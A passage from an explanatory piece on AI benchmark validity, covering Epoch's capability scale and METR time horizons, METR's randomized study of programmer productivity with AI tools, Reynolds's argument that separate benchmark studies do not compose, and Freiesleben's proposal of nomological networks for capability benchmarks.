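METR's time horizons come from a different procedure, so predicting them is a somewhat harder test. Epoch's scale accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons, more than most of the single benchmarks that Ho and colleagues tried. GPQA Diamond accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average time horizon for every model. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, but with only about ten models.

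Their formula for the time horizon in minutes, where C is a model's capability, is

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-4's capability score of 1.60 predicts a time horizon of 3.8 minutes, and GPT-5's score of 2.65 predicts about three hours. METR's own figures are about the same. But a difference of 0.2 in capability doubles the predicted time horizon, and the scores of the ten best models spanned roughly that much when Ho and colleagues wrote. The scale is therefore much better at separating a 2023 model from a 2025 model than at separating the best current models from each other.

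Release date probably explains part of the 85%, as it does for the correlations between benchmarks. A stricter test would compare only models released within a few months of each other. Ho and colleagues extend the trend to forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

### Programmers at work

Researchers can test whether test results carry over to real work by randomizing access to AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools for each of 246 tasks. The programmers took about 20% longer when they could use the tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

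METR's later estimate, a speedup of about 20%, is probably too low, because some programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

On these figures, a job that takes ten hours without AI first took twelve hours with it, and later about eight. Time horizons grew about fivefold over roughly the same period, so they rose along with productivity, which is some support for them. But nobody could have calculated from that growth that the time taken with AI would fall by a third, and two estimates are too few to fit a curve to. Time horizons have therefore not been shown to predict productivity, except perhaps whether it rises or falls.

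### Why results from separate studies don't combine

People often combine several studies to bridge this gap. For example, a firm might conclude that its finished legal work will be good because a benchmark shows that a model reasons well about law and another study shows that lawyers catch most of the model's mistakes. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that such a conclusion can be unjustified even if each study is sound. Reynolds uses "projectibility" to refer to whether results justify a claim about unobserved cases.

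In one of his examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers who review drafts from a research tool catch 99% of invented citations. But the tool overlooks a decisive case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers aren't looking for missing cases. As a result, a fifth of the finished memos are seriously wrong, although the 90% and 99% figures are both correct.

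Sometimes the studies do fit together and the conclusion still fails. Suppose that reviewers catch 90% of all errors in drafts from two systems. The weak system mostly invents citations, which are easy to catch, and the strong one mostly leaves cases out. With invented numbers:

| Per 100 memos | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 40 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewers catch | 39 | 6 |
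| Errors left in the finished memos | 1 | 4 |
| Errors we would expect from the 90% | 4 | 1 |

The system with the better benchmark score produces the worse finished work.

Even if a test score correlates strongly with a second measure, and that measure correlates with usefulness at work, the score may correlate only weakly with usefulness. Epoch's scale and time horizons have an R² of 0.85, which is a correlation of about 0.92. If time horizons correlated 0.5 with usefulness at work, the correlation between Epoch's scale and usefulness could be anything from 0.13 to 0.80.

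Reynolds proposes that whenever studies are linked together, they should match in the system tested, the kind of cases, the working conditions, the outcome and the period, or someone should show that the difference doesn't matter. A firm can also measure errors in its own finished memos without linking studies, which supports using the tool there but doesn't validate the benchmark.

Sellers of legal research tools made this mistake when they advertised their tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved text from reliable databases. When researchers tested two of the tools, both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

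### A network of predictions around each ability

Reynolds starts from how someone wants to use a score, while Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, starts from what the ability means. When people hear that a model can reason, they expect it to have other abilities that go with reasoning in people. Freiesleben wants researchers to write those expectations down before they build the benchmark. For reasoning, they would list the tasks it covers, such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning, and its expected relations to other abilities, such as working memory. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such a web of relations a nomological network in 1955.

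Borsboom defends a stricter alternative, which requires that the ability exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too hard to establish for language models, because researchers have so far mostly found internal mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition. Borsboom doubts that a network of relations can determine what a psychological term refers to. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are sparse because people can take only so many tests, while a language model can take as many as researchers like.

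He suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model and revising it if abilities turn out to be related differently in machines. This would make claims about reasoning easier to refute. If a model did well on a reasoning benchmark but badly on the planning tasks in the network, we would have reason to doubt that the benchmark measures reasoning.

The network could be too easy to confirm. Every pair of benchmarks in Zhu's data correlates positively, so almost any prediction of a positive correlation will come true. It would be more informative to predict which abilities should not correlate, or what a model should be able to do outside the benchmarks. Even a well-confirmed network wouldn't show that a model is useful in a particular office, as Reynolds points out.

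In 2019, Chollet made a prediction of the more demanding kind, that a system with human-level skill at ARC could learn many other tasks from a few demonstrations. Now that models have nearly mastered the original puzzles, researchers can test this by giving one of those models a few demonstrations of jobs it has not practised. Legg and Veness have made no comparable prediction for AIQ.
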